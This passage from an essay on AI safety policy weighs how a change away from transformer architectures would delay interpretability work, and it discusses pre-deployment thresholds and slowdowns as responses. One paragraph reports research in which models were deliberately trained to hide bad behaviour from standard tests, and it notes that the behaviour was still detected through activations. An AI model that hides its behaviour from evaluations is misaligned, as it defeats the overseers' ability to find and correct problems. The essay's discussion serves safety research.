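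Having few connections doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues imposed a different kind of sparsity, allowing only a few neurons to be active at once, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse transformers among several designs that could reduce the need for analysis after training. But they expect such analysis to remain important in the medium term, because the systems in use still have conventional dense architectures. An interpretable design shortens the delay only if companies adopt it, which they are unlikely to do if it costs much more to train to the same performance.

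Potts discusses the common objection that simple systems with more computing power tend to beat systems designed around human knowledge. He replies that interpretability can also lead to simple, general improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3 and BASED. In such cases, researchers understood part of what the new design was supposed to do before anyone had trained it. That helps somewhat, although a network may learn to do the job differently from how its designers intended.

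### How urgent the problem is

Amodei's 2025 essay made the best-known case for speeding up interpretability, describing a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would be able to use interpretability to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced AI, somewhat as doctors use MRI scans. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. On those dates, reliable diagnosis would arrive three to nine years after the AI that needed it. Anthropic's own goal of using interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027 was sooner but less demanding.

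He based his forecast for interpretability on the progress made on transformers. A change of architecture during those years would increase the time needed, which would strengthen his argument. The November 2026 results on research judgment weaken it somewhat, because they suggest that his earliest date for such powerful AI was too early.

Sceptics mainly reply that safety doesn't have to wait for interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice, and report the criticism that treating interpretability as the goal rules out other solutions too early. Potts, who supports the field, wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. Tests like these need little adjustment when the architecture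 changes. If they are good enough, a delay in interpretability matters much less than Amodei thought.

But Potts also expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose and situations became more adversarial, which is why he would invest in interpretability for the long term. Barez and colleagues describe some evidence for this, in which researchers deliberately trained models to hide bad behaviour from standard tests but could still detect it by studying the models' activations. That method needed only activations, so it is one of the easier ones to move to a new architecture. The sceptics therefore seem right that a new design wouldn't leave people without any safeguards, and Amodei seems right that the first ones available would be the shallower ones.

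### Proposed responses

The response that takes the least effort is to develop methods that don't depend on the architecture. Barez and colleagues call for research into which findings are specific to transformers and which hold for neural networks in general, and Sharkey and colleagues suggest comparing several families of models. But the most general methods, such as probing, often reveal the least about how a network computes. Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention heads explained far more, and it depended on the exact form of attention. General methods would make a new architecture easier to understand in its first months, but researchers would still have to work out its particular mathematics.

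Another response is to do the interpretability work before deployment. Amodei wanted this kind of scan to become a key part of testing the most capable models. He opposed a legal requirement for the time being, because it wasn't clear what a law should require, and proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Barez and colleagues argue against waiting for complete understanding, because waiting would postpone benefits and the lessons of real-world use. They prefer clearly defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

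A threshold of this kind would move part of the delay for a new architecture to before its release. It would also give companies a reason to choose designs they can already analyse. But a vague threshold could do harm, because the first tools arrive long before a good explanation, and a company could present them as one. For example, in 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary committee that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false.

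Slowing down would require the most sacrifice of any response. Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. One year would cover a delay like that of Mamba's first circuit, but even two years would cover less than half of the transformer's 54 months. The lead also helps only if the companies that hold it agree to wait, and AI-assisted research tends to speed up development. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when new models arrive sooner, there is less time to check each one before it helps build the next.

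A narrower slowdown would apply only to the new architecture. A company could keep transformers for high-stakes work and use the new design elsewhere until researchers had analysed it. The company would lose little by waiting if the new design were only slightly better. If the design were much better, the company would lose more, and competitors who didn't wait would gain a larger advantage.
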